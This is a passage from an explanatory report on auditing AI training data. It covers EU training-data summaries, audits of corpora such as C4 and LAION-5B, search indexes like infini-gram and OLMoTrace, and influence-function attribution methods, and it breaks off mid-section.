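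The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but found none for. Google made 14 of these, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. IBM has four models on the list and no summary among the 80, even though it came first in the Transparency Index. IBM may well have disclosed similar information in other documents, but a rightsholder looking for the legally required summary would not find it.

The figure of 46 is the lab's preliminary judgment, and it could be too high or too low. The Commission lets developers use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical, so a model that seems to lack a summary may be covered by another model's. The true number could also be higher, because neither list includes any model from Alibaba or Moonshot, two major Chinese developers. In August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent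 have since joined it on the list.

### What auditors would need for tracing

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) describes the most common faults in the public summaries. Three of these would make it much harder to trace training data.

Most developers said that they had used Common Crawl but did not say which snapshots, so an auditor could not tell whether they had downloaded the council's page before or after the council corrected the wall's height on it. This is partly because the template doesn't explicitly require developers to list every snapshot. It calls for the name of each large dataset and a link to it, and mentions Common Crawl snapshots as an example.

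No developer in the August review had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for a list. Developers who rely entirely on Common Crawl don't need to provide one, but that exception doesn't cover companies that run their own crawlers, such as Anthropic. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. A list of domains might have shown whether Reddit was a major source, but the lab found no information about domains in Anthropic's summary. Some companies, including Mistral, also did not name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

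Developers also used one document for several models. Google's summaries covered whole families, such as Gemini Pro, even where the lab thought the models differed significantly in their training. Models may share a summary only if their separate summaries would be identical. If a newer model refuses requests that an older one accepted, an auditor can't use a shared summary to find out what changed in the training data. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differed in important ways.

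Even where a developer had filled in a field, the wording could be vague. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a particular method to filter out illegal content. Readers can't tell from these statements what either company did for a given model. The statements are also almost impossible to disprove, so checking them would achieve little.

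The summaries were hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the lab found some others almost by accident. The Commission wants each summary to be clearly visible on the developer's official website and to accompany the model wherever the developer distributes it. Scientists solved part of this problem with searchable indexes and persistent identifiers, but the EU requires neither for summaries.

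### The same field in different documents

Developers' answers in the field for public datasets can differ widely. The field is important for tracing training data because much pretraining text comes from collections that anyone can download.

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote in its Phi-4 file that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues considered this neither relevant nor clear, and gave the file 4% for transparency on public datasets. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 received 96% for the same section and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus 100%. Both developers named specific datasets, as the template asks, which an auditor can download and search. Phi-4 is a small open-weight model, not one of the most capable. Because it came out before the EU duty began, Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary. The company's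 more recent summaries have received better grades, mostly C+ for transparency.

The frontier developers at least confirm that they used public data, but they give much less detail than an open project can. For Olmo 3, an auditor can look up the council's page in the indexes of the snapshots the team used and find every capture that could have entered the corpus. An auditor can't do this search if a developer's summary lists only "Common Crawl".

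Only about one in 26 of Olmo 3's web documents remained after filtering and deduplication, so even a full list of snapshots would not show which documents were kept. The council could not determine from a disclosure under the EU template whether a developer had kept the council's page. To find out, an auditor needs the finished corpus or a record of what the filters did to each document.

### How developers and regulators have responded

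Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not respond. The template had been public for about six months by then. All three companies published summaries later that year, which suggests that the requirements were possible to understand. But the lab's grades suggest that the companies and the researchers still disagree about how much detail is enough.

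The researchers asked the four smaller developers to discuss their results. When the article was written, only the Apertus team had replied, and Apertus already had the best scores of the five developers. The team accepted the faults the researchers had found, promised to take them into account in its next summary, and said that this kind of assessment could help small and open developers fill in the form.

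Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply with California's AB 2013, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. xAI has also published a disclosure but is asking the courts to free it from the obligation to do so.

The AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries, according to Euractiv reporting cited by the AI Accountability Lab. The lab's grades have no legal force and reflect the views of researchers who openly want the law to strengthen people's rights. How strictly the AI Office interprets "sufficiently detailed" will matter more than the number of summaries. If it accepts the current ones, other developers will have little reason to write better ones.

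The Commission can also revise the template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Recommendations* (2026) propose more structured questions, guidance on what a good answer contains, and a central website where developers would fill in a form and the public could find every summary. Experience with BioSample suggests that structured questions will achieve little unless the form rejects bad answers. A form could require the standard name of each Common Crawl snapshot, such as CC-MAIN-2024-10, and check it automatically against the archive's list. This would catch missing or misspelled names, but not a snapshot that the developer used but didn't report.

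## What can an auditor find by searching a training corpus?

An auditor who can examine the data doesn't have to rely on the developer's description. Researchers have examined several public datasets and often found problems that the makers had not reported. Newer tools can search trillions of tokens within seconds. A match proves only that the text was in the corpus, though it is easy to infer more.

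### What the filters removed from C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. It holds 156 billion tokens, and Google trained its T5 models on it. The researchers published their filtering scripts, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues released a copy that anyone could download, then studied its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

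"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" reports that patents.google.com contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Google translates foreign patents into English by machine, and more than 10% of the patents in C4 came from offices that require applications in a language other than English. Some of those offices also accept English translations, so the share of machine-translated patents may be lower. A list of top domains, like the one in the EU template, would have included the patent site but would not have shown that some of its text was machine-translated.

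C4's makers had also dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which included sexual terms and slurs. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter, which brought back about 30 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter also affected some varieties of English much more than others:

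| Variety of English | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A program assigned each document to a variety using patterns learned from tweets and US census data. It may have treated some of the listed words as signs of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. The team could estimate these rates only by recreating a less filtered version of C4, because C4 itself does not contain the removed pages.

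Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a bias in a model built on T5. They asked the model 294,000 questions that each required a choice between two ethnic groups, and it tended to link "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The two results are consistent, but the team says it did not show that the pattern in C4 caused the model's bias. The model was later trained on other data as well, which could have contributed.

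### Wrong language labels

Many corpora label each document's language, usually with software. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked these labels by hand in five public datasets. Fifty-one volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language-specific collections. They found no usable text in 15 collections, and less than half of the text was usable in 87.

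An auditor can find wrong language labels that would pass a format check. In the mC4 dataset, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, 48 collections labeled with sign language codes contained ordinary written text, mostly in English or Spanish.

The makers could easily have missed the problem because the worst collections were small. In mC4, the average language had 72% correct lines, but weighting languages by their size in the corpus raises the figure to 93%. One quality score for a whole corpus can therefore hide languages with almost no usable text. The results don't describe a typical language, though, because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections.

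Volunteers could do the check without knowing the language, by using dictionaries and web searches. In one dataset, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. Software was a poor substitute for this manual check. When the team used a stronger language classifier to clean the noisiest collections, the median share of correct text rose from 14% to 44%, but the classifier also removed about three-quarters of the correct text.

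*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) presents a new version of OSCAR, one of the five datasets, in which its makers try to fix problems that Caswell and colleagues had pointed out. It also notes that keeping a large multilingual corpus up to date by hand remains very expensive.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B consists of links to images, so an auditor has to check what the links lead to. Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Researchers may not legally look for such images, so Thiel relied on child protection organisations' hashes of known material.

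Thiel explained the method in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). LAION had published a score for how likely each image was to be explicit, which helped narrow the search. Thiel sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with perceptual hashes of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed the matches. Thiel also compared the exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with an American list of hashes.

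Thiel's study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION's image dataset, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so the audit could not examine some images that developers had used for training. LAION, a non-profit organisation, took the dataset offline.

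LAION's *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (2024) describes the cleaned version that followed eight months later. LAION had calculated hashes of the images in early 2023, following Carlini and colleagues' study. It compared those hashes with more than 16 million from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening them. The matches it reports from the separate lists add up to 2,861, more than the number of links removed, presumably because some images were on more than one list.

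LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that bound covers only material its partners already knew about, and exact hashes miss resized copies. Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what the study found. Thiel also suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check generators whose developers keep their training data secret.

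### How a text index works

For text, an auditor often wants to find a particular phrase. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine around a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For a corpus of five words, "the river and the wall", the list looks like this:

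| Line | Text from this position to the end | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | and the wall | 3 |
| 2 | river and the wall | 2 |
| 3 | the river and the wall | 1 |
| 4 | the wall | 4 |
| 5 | wall | 5 |

All occurrences of a phrase end up next to each other in the list. A search for "the" finds lines 3 and 4, so the word occurs twice, at positions 1 and 4. To find these lines, the engine looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion entries this way takes about 40 steps. The real index sorts the numbers that stand for tokens instead of words, but it works the same way.

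The list also helps when the full phrase isn't in the corpus. "The wall collapsed" would fall between lines 4 and 5. One of those two neighbours must share the longest opening with it, and line 4 shares two words. One search therefore finds the longest match.

An infini-gram index needs 7 bytes per token, so one for Olmo 3's final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would take up about 42 terabytes. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index that is only 44% the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Searches are slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a 1,000-character phrase, but users can also search the documents' metadata.

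Xu and colleagues searched their index for test questions that had leaked into web data. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. Of 24 widely used tests, 12 had noticeable leakage, and the share of dirty items reached 40% in SQuAD, a reading test.

The result can depend heavily on what the auditor searches for. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage that the questions are about. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a corpus could match them without containing a single SQuAD question. Dodge and colleagues had seen the same effect with QNLI, another test based on Wikipedia, when they found 53.6% of its sentences in C4 but only 1.8% of its questions.

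### Tracing one sentence with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI used infini-gram to build OLMoTrace, which compares a model's answers with its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, indexed the full training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. This came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data for midtraining and post-training. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

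1. Find each stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the rarest stretches, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the answer.

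The program measures a stretch's rarity by multiplying together each token's share of the training data. Two tokens that each make up 1 in 100,000 of the total have a product of 1 in 10 billion, while four common tokens that each make up 1 in 20 have a product of 1 in 160,000. The program would therefore keep the two-token stretch first, because it is rarer.

In one example, a model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace highlighted the whole phrase. The program searches the training corpus for matches starting at each word. Starting at "The", it found a match that ran to the comma after "Fair". It would drop a match from "space" to the same comma because the longer match contains it. The user can open a matching document to read the text around the phrase. For most pretraining documents, the user can also see the URL of the original page and judge whether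 the source is reliable.

OLMoTrace displayed ten documents for this phrase, the most it can show. If a phrase occurs more than ten times, the program picks ten occurrences at random. An auditor who wants to know how often the phrase occurs would need a separate count. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

### Missed and misleading matches

Exact matching misses a source whose wording is even slightly different. A page in Spanish, or one that called the event the "World's Fair", would not match the phrase above, even if the model had learned the date from that page. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with computer code. When researchers renamed the variables in a program, OLMoTrace still did well on excerpts of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On excerpts longer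 than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many programs share, and OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

Common phrases cause the opposite problem, because they match documents that have little to do with the answer. OLMoTrace filters out the most ordinary phrases, but some irrelevant documents remain. Liu, Blanton and colleagues had a language model rate the relevance of the documents returned for 98 conversations. It rated the first document relevant in 63% of the conversations and rated 55% of all top-five documents relevant.

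A match can also be relevant without being the source of the model's output. In another example, a model solved a competition math problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of its solution in the post-training data. In that line, the model calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. Anyone who solved the problem this way might write the same line, so the match is weak evidence that the model copied it.

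Longer answers often split into several matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, in which one match ended with "won the 1988" and the next began with "Eurovision Song Contest". The two matches may come from different documents, so the whole sentence may not appear in any one document.

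The review goes too far in saying that this process makes it possible to attribute memorised content to its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true. The model may have learned the same fact from hundreds of other pages. The deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also showed that a model can complete a passage word for word when no exact copy was in its training data. An auditor needs causal attribution methods to estimate which documents affected an answer.

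### Which corpora an auditor can search

An auditor can run these searches only if the developer publishes its corpus or lets others query an index. The Allen Institute's Dolma 3 is one of the largest public corpora, with 9.3 trillion tokens according to InfoQ (2025), and the institute offers OLMoTrace alongside it. An auditor has to choose the release that matches the model. Olmo 3's final mix was smaller than Dolma 3, so a document in Dolma 3 was not necessarily in the training data. For the later Olmo 3.1 model, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links to a mix labeled as 5.5 trillion tokens.

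Researchers may search a corpus that the model wasn't trained on. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used an existing public index of Dolma v1.7 because the corpus was so large, and lists Dolma v1.7 as the pretraining data for two sizes of OLMo 2. Liu, Blanton and colleagues name a different collection, olmo-mix-1124, for the largest OLMo 2 model. If the smaller models were also trained on olmo-mix-1124, the study searched the wrong corpus, and some of its matches and misses may be errors.

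Dolma and similar web corpora often come with an open licence called ODC-By, which covers the collection but not the documents in it, whose authors keep their copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tried to build a corpus using only public-domain or openly licensed documents. The result is 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books and code.

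Kandpal and colleagues' main difficulty was "license laundering", where someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. The false licence looks like any other in the metadata. They therefore used only sources where they were confident the copyright holder had supplied the licence. This ruled out the research index OpenAlex and the video transcript collection YouTube Commons. They chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand instead.

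Ordinary web pages needed similar care. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages that mention a Creative Commons licence, but such a notice may apply only to a photograph on the page. So they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. They warn that some wrongly licensed documents probably remain, but don't estimate how many. Owners may also have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024.

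Common Corpus is a similar project of about the same size that covers more languages. Kandpal and colleagues criticise it for using OpenAlex, which is known to have inaccurate licence data, and for not keeping full licence information for every document. They made a competing dataset, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the second criticism matters for any audit because an auditor who has only a general list of permitted licences can't check whether a particular document's licence was valid.

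Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) observe in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that most pretraining datasets have little or no metadata about where their documents came from. Even the URLs that OLMoTrace displays don't identify the version of a page.

### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Once a corpus is public, its makers may be unable to withdraw it. Academic researchers created BookCorpus to train a model that compares sentences, and Google later used it to train the language model BERT. Critics then found that it contained problematic content and probably violated copyright. Desai and colleagues report that its makers no longer distribute it but that other sites still do. The Pile, another corpus, went offline after a copyright complaint about a collection of books in it, but developers kept using the corpus.

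An index can also preserve a withdrawn corpus. Xu and colleagues included the Pile's training set in their 2025 index, whose format lets users reconstruct a document's text. The text would therefore remain available while the index stayed online, even if every copy of the original files were deleted.

Scientific repositories can handle a withdrawal by pointing the dataset's DOI to a notice. For a training corpus, a good notice would give the withdrawn version, the date, the reason and the replacement. It could also list the hashes of the withdrawn files so that people can recognise copies under other names. The notice wouldn't remove those copies, though, and someone who downloads BookCorpus from another site may never see the notice.

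A detailed removal notice can do harm. Thiel pointed out that a public list of the links removed from LAION-5B would direct people to illegal images. To avoid this, LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, most of them harmless. Anyone with an old copy can delete every link that is missing from the new version without learning which few thousand led to illegal images.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the new version but also called for developers to withdraw the "tainted models". The company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion around the time of the re-release, eight months after Thiel's report. Thiel estimated that developers had built thousands of other models on versions like it. To find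 them all, an auditor would need a record of each model's parent model and the dataset version it derives from.

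## Can a model's output be traced to the documents that caused it?

Text that matches an output did not necessarily cause it, so researchers have developed training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output. In a test on a small model, the most thorough method predicted the effect of removing data almost perfectly, but it has to replay the whole training run. The methods used on large models need less computation. They find relevant text more often than chance but predict the effect of removing data much less accurately, and a simple text search is sometimes better at finding the source of a fact.

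### The effect of removing a document

Suppose a user asks a model how high the town council's flood wall is, and the model answers "3 metres". Retraining the model without the council's page (counterfactual retraining) would show whether the page caused this answer. The usual measure is the query loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer. If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2 without the page, the loss would rise from 0.22 to 1.61.

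The result also depends on the rest of the corpus. If a local newspaper had also reported the wall's height, removing either document alone might change nothing, even though the model needed at least one of them. Tests that remove one document at a time miss this shared influence.

Training is also partly random, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary between runs. To be confident that a small difference came from the missing page, an auditor would have to train both versions several times, which multiplies an already high cost.

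### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing an example from the training data would change a single trained model. *Under the Influence* (2026), by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, traces them to robust statistics in the 1970s and credits Koh and Liang with adapting them to deep learning in 2017.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over n examples. At the minimum, the gradient of L (its slope, written ∇L) is zero. If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, the new minimum satisfies

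∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on z. Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes around the minimum. Where the loss curves steeply, the parameters move less. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting change in θ by the gradient of the query loss gives the estimate:

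change in query loss ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing z would raise the query loss, so z made the answer more likely. Many papers leave out 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking of examples. Others put a minus sign in front because they describe adding weight to z, so an auditor comparing two tools should check their signs first.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how close the estimate gets. Suppose it learns from the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)². The best θ is their mean, 5. Removing 8 lowers the mean to 4, a change of −1. The estimate divides the gradient on 8, which is 5 − 8 = −3, by the curvature, 1, and by the number of examples, 4, giving −0.75. It falls short because it uses the original curvature, though removing 8 removes a quarter of it. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining curvature, 0.75,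 gives the correct −1.

If the query is how well the model predicts the number 7, its gradient is 5 − 7 = −2. The influence score for removing 8 is then (−2)(−3)/4 = 1.5. Removing 8 actually raises the loss from 2 to 4.5, a change of 2.5. The estimate is too small, but its sign correctly indicates that 8 is helpful.

### Why large networks make the estimate less reliable

In the example, the prediction becomes more accurate as the amount of data grows. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change in the mean would be off by only 0.1%. A language model has far more training examples than that, but it doesn't meet other assumptions that hold in the example.

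The formula assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train networks to that point, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. H may then have no inverse, or a misleading one. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature. This makes the calculation possible but changes the result. Adding 1 to the curvature in the example would halve the estimate to −0.375.

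The curvature of a network also changes as its parameters move, so the estimate gets worse the further they move. Li and colleagues compared deleting examples with reweighting them on a small image classifier, and found that the estimated ranking drifted further from the exact one as they increased an example's weight. This is a problem for auditors, who usually want to know about a whole newspaper archive rather than a single article. Adding up the articles' scores assumes that their effects are independent.

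### How researchers make the calculation affordable

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, which no computer can store. The simplest way around this is to ignore curvature and measure the similarity between the gradients of the query and the training example.

A method called K-FAC keeps some of the curvature. It treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass over the training data.

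Gradients take up a lot of space too, because each one has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Projection shrinks each gradient to a shorter list of numbers by combining its entries at random, in a way that roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. Shorter lists save space but lose accuracy, a trade-off that Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured on the small model GPT-2 with 233,000 training passages. They scored each method by how well it predicted the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

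| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, without projection | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, with long projections | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoGRA, with shorter projections | 144 GiB | 56 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, compressed | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |

EK-FAC needs little storage but takes a long time because it recalculates the training gradients for each batch of queries. LoRIF compresses each projected gradient further and simplifies the curvature. Its developers ran it on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only to trace fine-tuning data. Their largest dataset had 3.8 million examples, while Olmo 3's web collection has 9.7 billion documents.

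Researchers can also score only some of the corpus. They may draw a random sample, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with 5 million sentences, or use a fast index to find the stored gradients closest to the query's. A document that isn't selected gets no score, even if it strongly influenced the output.

### What the early studies found about facts and reasoning

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 applied influence functions to large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC and inspected the highest-scoring training text. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the scores mostly reflected surface features such as shared wording, although larger models showed more abstract connections.

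*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which combines projection with a simplified curvature estimate. TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding text that states a fact. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Many of the examples TrackStar ranked highly supported the answer indirectly without stating the fact, for instance by making a name or a type of answer more likely.

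*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) compared which documents influenced answers to factual and reasoning questions, using models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models drew on mostly different documents for each factual question. A document often had a similar influence across reasoning questions of the same type, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure from it. Even for factual questions, a supporting document was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

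These results did not establish that the highest-scoring documents caused the outputs, because nobody had retrained these large models without those documents. The difference between facts and reasoning is plausible, but it could partly reflect the method, since facts, unlike procedures, have distinctive names to match.

### Checking attribution against retraining

To test influence functions, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical feature or fact, and trained again. For cases that only the models trained on the full data got right, they checked whether the ten sentences that influence functions scored highest contained the removed feature or fact.

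For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right feature. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best attribution method reached only 30%, while BM25 reached 100% because it could match the word "himself". For facts, the best result was 35%. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, so neither is clearly better overall.

Facts were hard to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia correctly answered 20.5% of the questions that its corpus supported, and removing the relevant sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Some answers improved. For example, after removing Warsaw, a model that had wrongly named another city as the Czech capital could correctly choose Prague. Among the sentences that K-FAC rated most influential, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned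 both. Sindlinger and colleagues argue that such sentences can still be relevant, since they make "Paris" a more likely answer in general. If so, they influence the answer but are not sources in the sense a reader would expect. Each result comes from a single training run.

Another approach is to test whether scores can predict the results of many retraining runs. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, present an open-source library of attribution methods and compare four of them on GPT-2. They fine-tuned 400 versions of the model for comparison and measured how well each method predicted their losses on 50 queries:

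| Method | How it treats the training run | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses one saved model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses one saved model and projected gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC's result shows that the effect of training data on a model's output can be predicted, at least for a small model in a controlled setting. Most of the error in the other methods therefore seems to come from their shortcuts. But MAGIC has to be part of the training run or repeat it, and this result came from a short fine-tuning run. Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC to trace a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity to individual tokens in 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a biosecurity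 test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) shows why methods that follow the training run need such detailed records. In the one-parameter example, suppose each training step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the mean. If the value 8 gives θ an extra push at one step, each later step removes 10% of what remains of that push, leaving about 35% after ten steps. An example's effect therefore depends on when the model saw it, what came afterwards and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

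Most developers use the AdamW optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example can keep affecting later steps after its batch has passed. Older methods assume an optimiser without these averages. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW, the correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining rose from 0.37 to 0.73 in one GPT-2 test. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Accuracy also fell for examples seen many steps before the end of training, which suggests that the early part of a long pretraining run would be the hardest to trace.

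Scores can also pick out relevant documents whose removal makes little difference. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) that tried to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens worked much better, cutting toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Whole documents were too coarse a unit because the harmful material was often a short passage in otherwise ordinary text.

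Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves pretraining. Developers would use it to identify what useful text has in common, select new data on that basis, and see whether the model improves more than it does with less resource-intensive selection methods, given the same total resources. They have not run this test. It would suit developers better than auditors, because a model may gain nothing more from text it has already learned from. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

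### Where text search does better

BM25 does not use the model, so it cannot measure influence. It still beats attribution methods in some tests of finding the source of a fact, and loses to them in others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain these conflicting results in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by changing one property of the data at a time.

Researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK, a projection method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the question's format reduced TRAK's success rate almost to zero.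 BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names. A web corpus has both problems, since it contains many accounts of the same facts and many pages with similar wording.

Yu and colleagues found that the methods diluted the evidence by averaging the score over every token in a document, when only a few tokens stated the fact. The usual loss made this worse, because its gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. When p is 0.99, the gradient on that token is only 1% of its full size. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods where they tried both changes.

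They confirmed part of this by retraining. On a separate set of facts, they removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, which lowered its accuracy by 30%. The drop grew to 46% with the corrected loss and token selection. For TRAK, the corrected loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. Some of attribution's poor record thus comes from design choices that researchers can fix.

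*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a case in which attribution outperformed simpler methods. The training data included false facts, for example with "Canada" in place of "Italy". After retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each name, the model repeated fewer of the false facts if attribution, rather than a simpler method, had ranked the examples.

Other researchers look for the likely source of an output without testing whether it caused the output. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then asked questions that each had a known source. They included decoys that resembled the right article but lacked the answer, and disguised some questions, for instance by wrapping them in a role-play. The best ordinary search method placed a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average, compared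 with 52.2% for a ranking model the team trained on examples with known sources.

This could give an auditor a useful list of documents to read. But the team trained the ranking model on questions whose sources they already knew, and nobody has such questions for a real pretraining corpus.

### Tracing predictions and internal parts

Sometimes an auditor can compare a model's prediction directly with the statistics of its corpus. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counts how often each token follows a given context:

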